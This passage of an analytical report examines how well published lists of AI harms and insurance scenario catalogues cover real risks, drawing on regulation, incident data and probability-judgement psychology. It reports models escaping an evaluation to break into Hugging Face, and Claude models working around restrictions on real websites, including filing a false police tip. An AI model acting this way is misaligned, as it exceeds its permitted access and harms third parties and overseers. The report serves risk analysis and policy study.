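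Simulation also becomes less efficient. For the heaviest tail, halving the typical error in the average takes about 64 times as many random draws, instead of four times as many. If doubling the loss only halved the frequency, or reduced it by less, the average would be infinite. No finite list would be close to such a distribution, and the results of Dupačová and colleagues, which require finite averages, would not apply.

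Real losses have upper limits, but these may be too high to help. A contractual cap is often much lower. If the insurer in the example never pays more than $100bn for one event, then H, I and J each cost it exactly $100bn. H then represents its class perfectly, and how heavy the tail is beyond that point no longer matters to the insurer.

### When the premises hold

The case for short lists relied on the assumptions that most of the harm that matters comes from a few mechanisms and that each scenario is typical of its class. Both assumptions can hold for one purpose but not another.

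| What the list has to get right | A few mechanisms are enough if | A scenario can represent its class if |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | The omitted events, with frequency multiplied by loss, add up to little | Its loss equals the average of the class, which may be far from the typical loss |
| 1-in-200-year loss | Events larger than the list's own estimate, listed or not, come less than 0.005 times a year in total | The whole class is on the same side of that loss as the scenario |
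| Results for many firms | The list includes every event in the tail of any firm | The events in the class hurt the same firms in similar proportions |

The set D, G and H gives the correct 1-in-200-year loss because it meets the condition for that measure. It contains no event above $100bn, and the omitted events above that size, I and J, together occur 0.003 times a year, which is below the 1-in-200 threshold of 0.005. Adding a missing event can only raise the 1-in-200-year loss, so an incomplete list with correct rates still gives a minimum for it.

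A scenario doesn't have to be typical to represent its class. A survival test checks only whether an event would ruin the firm, so if every event in a class would, any of them can represent it, however much the losses vary. Estimating an average requires a scenario at the mean of the class, and in a heavy-tailed class hardly any event is close to the mean.

Checking most of these conditions requires at least a bound on how frequent and how large the events missing from the list could be. A hurricane modeller can get that bound from the full catalogue, except for events the catalogue itself lacks. Nobody has such a catalogue for AI catastrophes.

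An insurer can still make a short list of scenarios sufficient by capping its cover, as some did for floods in Thailand. If it limits its total payments for AI-related losses to $200 million a year, it needs only one scenario to test whether it would survive, the one in which it pays the full $200 million.

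## What lists of AI harms leave out

Governments depend much more than insurers on experts correctly identifying in advance how AI could cause harm, because an insurer can cap what it pays for AI-related losses, while a government cannot cap the harm that AI does to the public. Several governments and companies have published lists of the AI harms that worry them most, and enough went wrong in 2025 and 2026 to compare those lists with what happened.

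Every short list of AI harms omits some, but random omissions are easier to correct for than systematic ones. Suppose a list contains 8 of 24 classes of harm, picked at random. On average it will contain a third of the expected harm, so an analyst could multiply its total by three to get a very rough but unbiased estimate. *Coverage bias* is the tendency of lists to omit some kinds of harm more often than others. If the omitted harms tend to be larger or smaller than the listed ones, multiplying by three gives the wrong answer even on average.

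Coverage bias also makes pooling lists less useful. If ten lists each omit two-thirds of the classes independently, fewer than 2% will be missing from all ten. But two-thirds will still be missing if all ten lists copy the same original.

### What the laws and companies list

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, specifies four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

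California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". As defined in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the AGORA database, this is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

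- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

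The companies' own policies mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself without human help) and automated AI research as examples. Individual policies may also name other harms.

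| Harm | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | METR's examples from company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Named | Named, if the model gives expert-level help | Biological weapons named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named, if no human meaningfully supervises the model | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named in part, as autonomous replication |
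| AI that automates AI research | Part of loss of control | – | Named |
| Violent crime, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | – | Named | – |
| Manipulation of large populations or leaders | Named | – | – |
| Damage to public mental health; concentration of power | Examples to consider | – | – |
| Failure of a widely used AI service | – | – | – |
| Duty to look for unlisted harms | Yes | No | Only for companies that signed the EU code |

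All the lists include weapons, cyberattacks and some form of lost control, assuming the collapse of infrastructure in GovAI's list of three includes cyberattacks. But the lists can use the same word for different events. People direct the attacks in SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, so none of those attacks would count under the two American laws, however much damage they did. None of the lists mentions the week-long failure of an AI provider, although insurers can picture such a failure fairly easily.

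Only the EU code requires developers to list possible risks beyond those it specifies, drawing on examples that include major accidents and risks to economic security and democratic processes. Developers must also write an "appropriate" number of scenarios for each risk they identify, and include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. But they may drop a risk that is not specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. They could therefore leave out harm to lonely chatbot users, because older models can cause it too.

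California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but it does not require the department to review the list of harms.

Even a listed harm can go unassessed. OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments that cover loss of control, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company has not done so for its latest models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

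### A third of the taxonomy

A research team at MIT checked a much larger set of lists for *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into a database, sorted them into 24 subdomains, such as "compromise of privacy", and recorded which subdomains each framework discusses. In the latest count, in the paper's supplement, the median framework covers 8 of the 24. Individual frameworks cover between 1 and 20, so none covers them all.

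Progress has been slow, if there has been any. In 2024, when the taxonomy had 23 subdomains, the average framework covered 34% of them, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL).

The count gives every subdomain the same weight, so a third of the subdomains may account for far more or far less than a third of the harm. It also treats a passing mention the same as a full chapter. Some frameworks are narrow on purpose, and leaving out bioweapons is not a flaw in a framework about privacy. And because the MIT team drew its risks from published frameworks, a framework's score doesn't drop when it omits a harm that nobody has written about.

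The count is better evidence of which harms people leave out. Of the 43 frameworks in the database in 2024, 63% discussed unfair discrimination, but only 12% discussed competitive dynamics and only one (2%) discussed the welfare and rights of AI systems. If each framework had covered a random 34% of the subdomains, the chance of a given subdomain appearing in at most one framework would have been about 1 in 2.5 million. The coverage is therefore biased, although some of the bias may be deliberate, since many people doubt that AI systems have any welfare to harm.

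Laws and policies show a similar pattern. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate the documents in the AGORA database against the same taxonomy. The least-covered subdomains were AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

### Where the bias comes from

Some lists are biased towards past events because researchers build them from records of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added two such lists, one based on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and the other on 135 involving chatbots. They are a good guide to common harms, but they leave out harms that have not happened yet, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. SaferAI's filter for historical prevalence had the same effect. The legal lists depend less on AI's own record, but they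 still reflect older concerns. For example, officials grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together long before chatbots were a concern.

Regulators want rules that developers can test. For each of its four specified risks, the EU code requires developers to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. A laboratory can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, but not whether it will concentrate political power, which depends on customers, competitors and governments. The code allows looser criteria for risks outside the four, so its drafters had a reason to specify only risks they thought developers could measure.

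The unit of measurement can also exclude harms. California counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage. If an AI provider's service went down for a week, its customers might lose billions in sales without any damage to their property.

People also tend to list the harms that they are responsible for. Developers assess their own models, and insurers list events that their policies might pay for. California's list excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which is a sensible limit for a state. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's pivot to military uses of AI as an emerging source of harm. Dividing up harms this way only works if someone is responsible for each one, and nobody is clearly responsible for harm that arises from interactions between two companies' models.

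Sudden events with one cause are easier to write down than slow ones with many. Unlike a bombing, a gradual loss of trust in the news has no date, culprit or number of victims. SB 53 explicitly favors sudden events by requiring the harm to come from "a single incident". The EU code is more balanced. It lists speed, chain reactions and damage that is hard to reverse among the traits that can contribute to a systemic risk.

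Copying spreads these biases from one list to another. New York had its own definition of the harms its law was meant to prevent, but lawmakers replaced it with California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that they finished the change in March 2026. California's law also inspired one in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites bills from Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of consensus.

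Companies and governments also borrow from each other. California requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The EU's drafters took "international approaches" into account when they chose their four risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, draws mainly on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own comparison of company policies.

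Agreement between copied lists is not extra evidence that they contain the right harms. Copying does let a developer write one framework for both California and New York, and a list that many people adopt may still be a good one.

### Three comparisons with events

Lists written before an incident can show whether experts named the mechanism in advance. Three recent cases give mixed results.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The case fits two of the EU's classes, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also fits California's SB 53, enacted ten months earlier, which describes cyberattacks by a model without human oversight. This is good evidence that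 experts can identify mechanisms of harm in advance, at least broadly.

But naming the mechanism did not bring the hack under California's rules. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which an intrusion into a company's servers rarely does. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in Europe and that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

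OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, LAist, 2026).

Some smaller harms don't fit well into any class on the lists. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the tip was marked as spam. The closest class is loss of control, but it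 doesn't fit well because Anthropic could still stop its models and called the impact minimal.

Harm to vulnerable chatbot users fits these lists worst. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. None of SB 53's three kinds of conduct describes a harmful conversation. The EU code's "harmful manipulation" is closer, but it concerns attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. The code mentions public mental health only among its examples of other risks to consider.

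The code's reporting rules are broader than its list of risks. Zacherl's edition of the *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers 10 days to report a death that they reasonably suspect their model caused, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental health. A regulator could learn about a pattern of such cases from these reports, even though no specified risk covers it.

So the lists named the mechanism clearly in one case, roughly in another and not at all in the third. Three prominent incidents are not a random sample, and none was a catastrophe by California's definition. They show that experts can anticipate some mechanisms, but they are weak evidence of how much of the tail those mechanisms account for.

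### Harms that add up or interact

Small harms can add up to large ones. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and it contributes to one death a year for every 5 million of them. That makes 100 deaths a year, twice California's threshold of 50. But the deaths happen separately, so no single incident comes close to the threshold.

Slow harms are also easy to miss on an exceedance curve for single events. Suppose AI gradually makes a profession's skills worthless, at a cost of $1bn every year. A $100bn catastrophe that comes once in 200 years has a lower average annual loss, $0.5bn. Yet the slow harm produces no event for a modeller to put in a catalogue. A curve of total annual losses would include it, but only if somebody had thought to measure it.

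Even loss of control can happen slowly. A 2025 framework by Chin, which the MIT team added to its database, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A sudden loss might involve a model escaping from a laboratory, while a gradual one might involve people handing over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. A company could pass every test for sudden loss of control and still contribute to gradual loss.

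A list of separate harms can also miss the extra damage they do when they happen together. Suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals and a disease outbreak each happen in one year out of 100, and that each costs $10bn on its own. If both happen in the same year, the hospitals can't treat the sick and the total cost is $100bn. A list that prices each event separately gives an average annual loss of $0.2bn and a largest loss of $10bn.

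If the two events are unrelated, they coincide once in 10,000 years, and the average annual loss calculated from the list is nearly right. But if attackers sometimes plan them together, the events might coincide once in 1,000 years. The true average annual loss is then $0.28bn, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $100bn, ten times the largest loss on the list. The list includes both events but not their combination, and checking every combination takes far more work than writing the list.

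Harm can also come from AI systems that all work as intended. If trading agents from ten companies all sell at the same time in response to the same news, they could crash a market without any of them breaking a law or evading anyone's control. Each developer could test its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

### Lists meant for catastrophes

Defenders of these lists can reply that the lists are meant for catastrophes, so they don't fail by leaving out small harms. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, whereas the RAISE Act deals with catastrophic harm. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation by basing its rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks.

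The argument for dividing the labour is good, because a developer that had to assess fifty harms would probably assess many of them badly, and a bioweapon deserves more attention than a chatbot that invents a refund. The praise for focusing on demonstrated risks is less convincing, because the catastrophes that SB 53 defines are still hypothetical, while the actual hack of Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold.

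The reply also does not justify leaving out large harms. If criminals kept control of an AI system and used it to do $50bn of damage to computer systems, the attack would fall outside the American definition of catastrophic risk. So would a manipulation campaign that brought down a government, or a military disaster caused by lawful federal use of AI. The 100 deaths a year from chatbots would never count either, nor would a market crash caused by agents that did nothing wrong. An insurer or regulator that used the definition as its list of scenarios would miss all of these harms, however severe they were.

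Lists of AI harms also leave out near misses, which are small harms that carry information about large ones. As with reactors, that information is useful only if somebody notices it. Under the EU code, developers are to consider near misses when they identify risks. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York uses the same exception.

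Singer and colleagues say California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, the summary can leave out the Hugging Face hack.

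## How scenarios distort probability judgements

The case for short lists of AI harms assumes that readers treat a list as a sample and allow for what it leaves out. Psychologists have tested something close to this assumption since the 1970s, mostly with everyday questions, and have found four separate effects. People stay too close to numbers they have just seen, judge some stories more likely when they include more detail, give too little probability to whatever a list omits, and spread probability too evenly over whatever it includes.

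### Staying close to the first number

*Anchoring* occurs when a number or example people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then estimated the exact percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated four other anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found large effects on all four.

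A scenario is a much more persuasive anchor than a number from a spun wheel. An underwriter who has just calculated a $600 million loss from one described attack will probably start from that figure when estimating the average loss from all such attacks, and adjust too little.

Anchors can also make people too certain. In an online experiment with 732 participants, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) asked for whole probability distributions as well as averages. Participants who first saw an anchor gave narrower distributions.

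People judge probabilities differently when they are given a value and asked for its probability than when they are given a probability and asked for a value. Tversky and Kahneman took 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked one group for values that had only a 10% chance of being too low, or of being too high. They gave the group's median values to other people and asked for the odds. If the two groups' judgements had matched, the second group would have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1, equivalent to a 25% chance instead of 10%. The second group was closer to the truth, because the first had been overconfident. But an underwriter who is given a catastrophe scenario and has to estimate its probability is in the second group's position. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the same shift towards even odds could greatly exaggerate it.

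### Details that make a story seem likelier

Adding a detail to a story, such as the street corner in the Treasury's Atlanta scenario, can never make the story more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people's estimates follow this rule. They asked 245 students, and then 115 participants at a conference on forecasting, to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Some saw only an outcome, while others saw the same outcome with a cause added.

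| Who estimated | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

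Most of the forecasters were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still rated the invasion story more than three times as likely as the diplomatic break on its own.

The two sets of answers cannot both be right, but the results do not show which set is wrong. The story may have led its readers to overestimate the probability of an invasion followed by a break in relations. Or the people who saw only the outcome may have underestimated the probability of a break because they forgot how one could come about. In that case, the story corrected a mistake, which is what Carpenter and colleagues hope their AI scenarios will do. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main tool for assessing probabilities.

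They also speculate that the oil story added less because a price rise comes to mind anyway. If so, writing down a familiar scenario, such as an AI-assisted bioweapon, may raise probability estimates less than writing down an unfamiliar one.

Misunderstanding the word "probability" does not fully explain these errors, because people made similar ones in bets with real payoffs where the word never appeared. However, Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their questions to produce errors, so their results do not show how often such errors happen in ordinary work.

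### Ignoring what the list omits

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the closest experiment to reading an incomplete list of AI harms. They showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with seven branches including a final one for "all other problems", and asked them to divide 100 imaginary failures among the branches. Other people received the same tree with three branches missing. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The table shows how college students divided the failures.

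| Branch | Failures, full tree | Failures, shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism | 39 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

The last entry should have risen from 8 to 47, but the students put it at 14. They assigned the other 33 failures to the three branches they could still see, raising each branch's count by at least half.

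Experienced mechanics did better than the students, but their estimate for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. Experts on AI risk have less experience of AI catastrophes than mechanics have of broken-down cars, so their estimates may be closer to the students'.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) studied three possible explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. A prominent warning that a government's list of AI harms is incomplete should help if readers trust the list too much, but it won't help much if they simply cannot think of the missing harms.

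### Giving every entry a similar share

A person who knows nothing about the weather might start from different probabilities for the same event, depending on how the question is worded. If asked for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they might start from one-half, because there seem to be two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. If asked which day will be hottest, they might start from one-seventh for Sunday, because there are seven days.

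In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people start from an even split of probability over the listed events and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. Letting people answer with a range does not solve the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the number of categories also influenced lower and upper probabilities.

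A simple formula describes the effect:

judged share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × believed share,

where n is the number of entries on the list and w is the weight that a person gives to an even split. Suppose that an expert believes AI-assisted pandemics make up 4% of all AI catastrophes, and that w is 0.3. On a list with four entries, the expert's answer is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 4%, or 10.3%. On a list with 24 entries, it is about 4.1%. The expert has not changed their mind about pandemics.

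Whoever writes the list can therefore raise a class's share of the judged probability by splitting the class. In the car experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two.

Even spreading cannot fully explain the students' answer for the shortened tree. An even split over its four entries would assign 25 failures to "all other problems". Even spreading could therefore have lowered their answer from 47 towards 25, but not to 14, so they must also have neglected the missing branches.

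### Errors in both directions

A scenario happens only if every event in it happens, while an unlisted harm can happen in many different ways. People overestimate the probability of the first kind of outcome and underestimate the probability of the second. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which participants chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred betting on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. But they preferred the single draw to betting on getting red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

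Tversky and Kahneman use anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. People start from the chance of a single event and adjust too little. For the same reason, fifty unlisted ways for AI to cause a catastrophe could seem negligible together if each had a 0.1% chance per year. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening in a given year would be 4.9%.

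Readers' estimate of the total loss can be too high, too low or exactly right. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the listed scenarios cost an average of $4bn a year. Readers double that figure because the stories are vivid, and count only a fifth of the loss from everything else.

| True unlisted loss ($bn a year) | True total | Readers' estimate of listed loss | Readers' estimate of unlisted loss | Readers' total |
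|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

In the middle row the errors cancel out, so an insurer could set aside the right amount of money. But a government that divided its safety budget in proportion to these estimates would spend 89% on the listed scenarios, which cause only 44% of the loss.

### When several scenarios help

There is also evidence that scenarios can improve judgement. When people estimate an unknown quantity as a range, the range is usually too narrow. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it about 30% of the time. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which people widened their ranges after working through several scenarios. He argued that one bias offset another, because detailed stories make remote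 outcomes feel possible to people who would otherwise dismiss them.

Later results are less encouraging. In 2019 Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal reported that people forecast demand for a product less accurately when they received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario along with past sales. The forecasters seemed to favour whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. Van Veldhuizen and Wengström found that people gave narrower distributions after seeing a single anchor, which suggests that one scenario could narrow people's estimates, the opposite of what Schoemaker wanted from several.

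Wider ranges are more useful for testing whether a firm would survive than for estimating total risk. A firm that considers more outcomes is more likely to notice one that would ruin it, but widening a range does not correct an average that is too high or too low.

### Headlines and surveys about AI

Some critics worry that stories about AI catastrophe distract the public from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none.

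The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, larger experiment, those ratings rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

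This is good evidence against a strong distraction effect, at least from a single set of headlines, but it is less relevant to short lists. The survey named the present harms that participants rated, whereas readers of a short list may forget harms that nobody has named. Participants could also raise every rating at once, while the people with the fault tree had to divide a fixed total of 100 failures, as a regulator must divide a fixed budget.

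*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public, well behind jobs and children. This result does not show how likely people think a catastrophe is, because a message can fail to mobilise people who believe it.

In surveys of AI risk, the form of the question has had a much larger effect. In addition to running the 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000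 times lower.

The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to anchoring. One of the institute's staff expects experts to be less affected, but the survey did not test them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

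Experts may also be hard to persuade with a story. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, despite months of debate and cash rewards for persuading others. But nobody appears to have tested whether reading an AI reference scenario changes how likely professionals think its class is, or how likely they think the harms it leaves out are. An agency running an exercise like the Treasury's could test this cheaply by sending the full story to a random half of the underwriters and a one-line description of the class to the rest.

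### Remedies

Underwriters can estimate the probability of a class before they read its story, then revise the estimate afterwards. Participants in the forecasting tournament similarly gave their first forecasts before seeing anyone else's. The agency should keep both estimates, because the second may reflect both bias and something the underwriter learned from the story. Estimating first protects better against the influence of the story's details than Carpenter and colleagues' separation of writers from underwriters, because their underwriters still read the whole story before they judge it.

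An expert's first estimate can also anchor later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models an expert's answer as a mixture of their real belief, an even split across the categories, and two anchors from answers to previous questions. Asking for a whole distribution instead of one number should reduce anchoring, since van Veldhuizen and Wengström found less of it when they did so.

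Asking for counts instead of percentages can make it easier to see that a scenario is only part of its class. In one of their 1983 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% made this error. The rate was 11% when they also had to estimate beforehand how many of the men were over 55. An agency could ask underwriters to imagine 10,000 versions of next year and estimate how many contain an AI-assisted attack, and then how many of those match the scenario. Given the gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million, it should also ask some of the underwriters for percentages and publish both results.

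An explicit residual category is necessary but does not work well alone. The shortened fault tree had one, and the students still gave it less than a third of the probability it should have received. It would probably be safer to have a separate group, who have not seen the named scenarios, estimate the residual from how often past disasters were missing from the lists of risks made at the time. The estimate would at least be based on past cases rather than an impression, although there may be few cases to count.

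Writing several scenarios for each class of harm shows readers that the class is wider than any one story and gives them more than one anchor. But if cyberattacks get five scenarios and pandemics get one, readers who spread probability evenly across the scenarios will give cyberattacks five times as much as pandemics. The agency can reduce this problem by asking for the probability of each class as a whole and presenting the scenarios as examples.

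Showing different people different parts of a list can reveal how much they neglect the causes left out. Fischhoff and colleagues also tried a tree that showed only the starting system, ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". Students assigned 23 of 100 failures to "all other problems", when they should have assigned 61. They attributed the remaining 77 to the three named causes, while another group had attributed 86 to the battery, fuel system and engine. Because the two sets of causes don't overlap, the estimates should total no more than 100, but they total 163, an error that neither tree alone would have revealed.

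Using lists of different lengths can also help correct for even spreading. In the pandemic example, the expert's answers were 10.3% with four entries and about 4.1% with 24, a difference of 6.25 percentage points before rounding. In the formula, this difference equals w × (1/4 − 1/24), so w is 0.3 and the expert's real belief is 4%. In practice, the agency would have to ask different experts, whose beliefs and weights would vary, so the correction would be rough.

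Rotating scenarios makes losses harder to add up, so an agency could keep a fixed set for estimating losses and rotate only the lists it uses to ask about probabilities.

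## How to test whether a scenario list is representative

A scenario list can be good enough for one decision and badly wrong for another, so the decision has to be chosen before the list can be tested. Suppose an insurer with $150bn of capital must be able to pay its 1-in-200-year loss. In the ten-event catalogue that loss is $100bn, so the insurer passes. It would still pass if the modellers had overlooked event A, which costs $1bn and comes once in ten years. But if they overlooked event K, which costs $200bn and comes once in 200 years, the true 1-in-200-year loss is $200bn and the insurer is $50bn short. A test for this decision therefore has to find omissions like K, but not ones like A.

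The agency that runs the test should also write down the boundaries of each scenario class beforehand. Otherwise, it can widen a class later to fit whatever turns up.

### Compare the list with later events

The most direct test is to freeze the list on some date, wait, and classify the harms that occur afterward. Engineers have made similar checks on lists of industrial hazards. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor followed a chemical plant through construction and operation to see how complete a risk analysis had been. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes how Suokas compared hazard lists with accident reports. The standard method, a structured review of how a process could deviate from its design, had found 71% of the hazards in the reports.

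*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on 1,901 AI incidents. It compared each incident with the AI risks that the company involved had already named in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository as classes. In 55% of cases, the company had not named that type of risk beforehand. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to democratic processes. The law only requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, so these gaps aren't necessarily negligence. A filing can be a very poor list of risks for the public even if it is a fair one for shareholders.

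The score depends heavily on how broad the classes are. With 24 classes, 50% of the incidents were of a type the company did not disclose before or afterwards. That share dropped to 42% with seven broader classes, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match.

A perfect score is therefore a reason to examine the categories. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports that all 133 incidents it reviewed, from May to November 2025, fitted its categories. But the taxonomy was published that same November, so it had not been frozen before the incidents happened. Even if it had been, 133 matches out of 133 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 2% of incidents falling outside its categories.

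A list can also cover every event and still miss what makes some of them dangerous. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted 13,873 actions by 832 banned users of Anthropic's Claude into MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that SaferAI used. Every action fitted the catalogue, but it had no entry for using AI agents to chain the steps together without human direction, which was what distinguished the worst attackers. The attacker with the highest risk score used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers.

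Waiting for incidents to happen reveals little about rare harms. A type of event that happens on average once in 200 years has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in a five-year test. Data on near misses would help, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't. An agency that tests its list against a database of realised harms will not see near misses.

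### Audit the discarded scenarios

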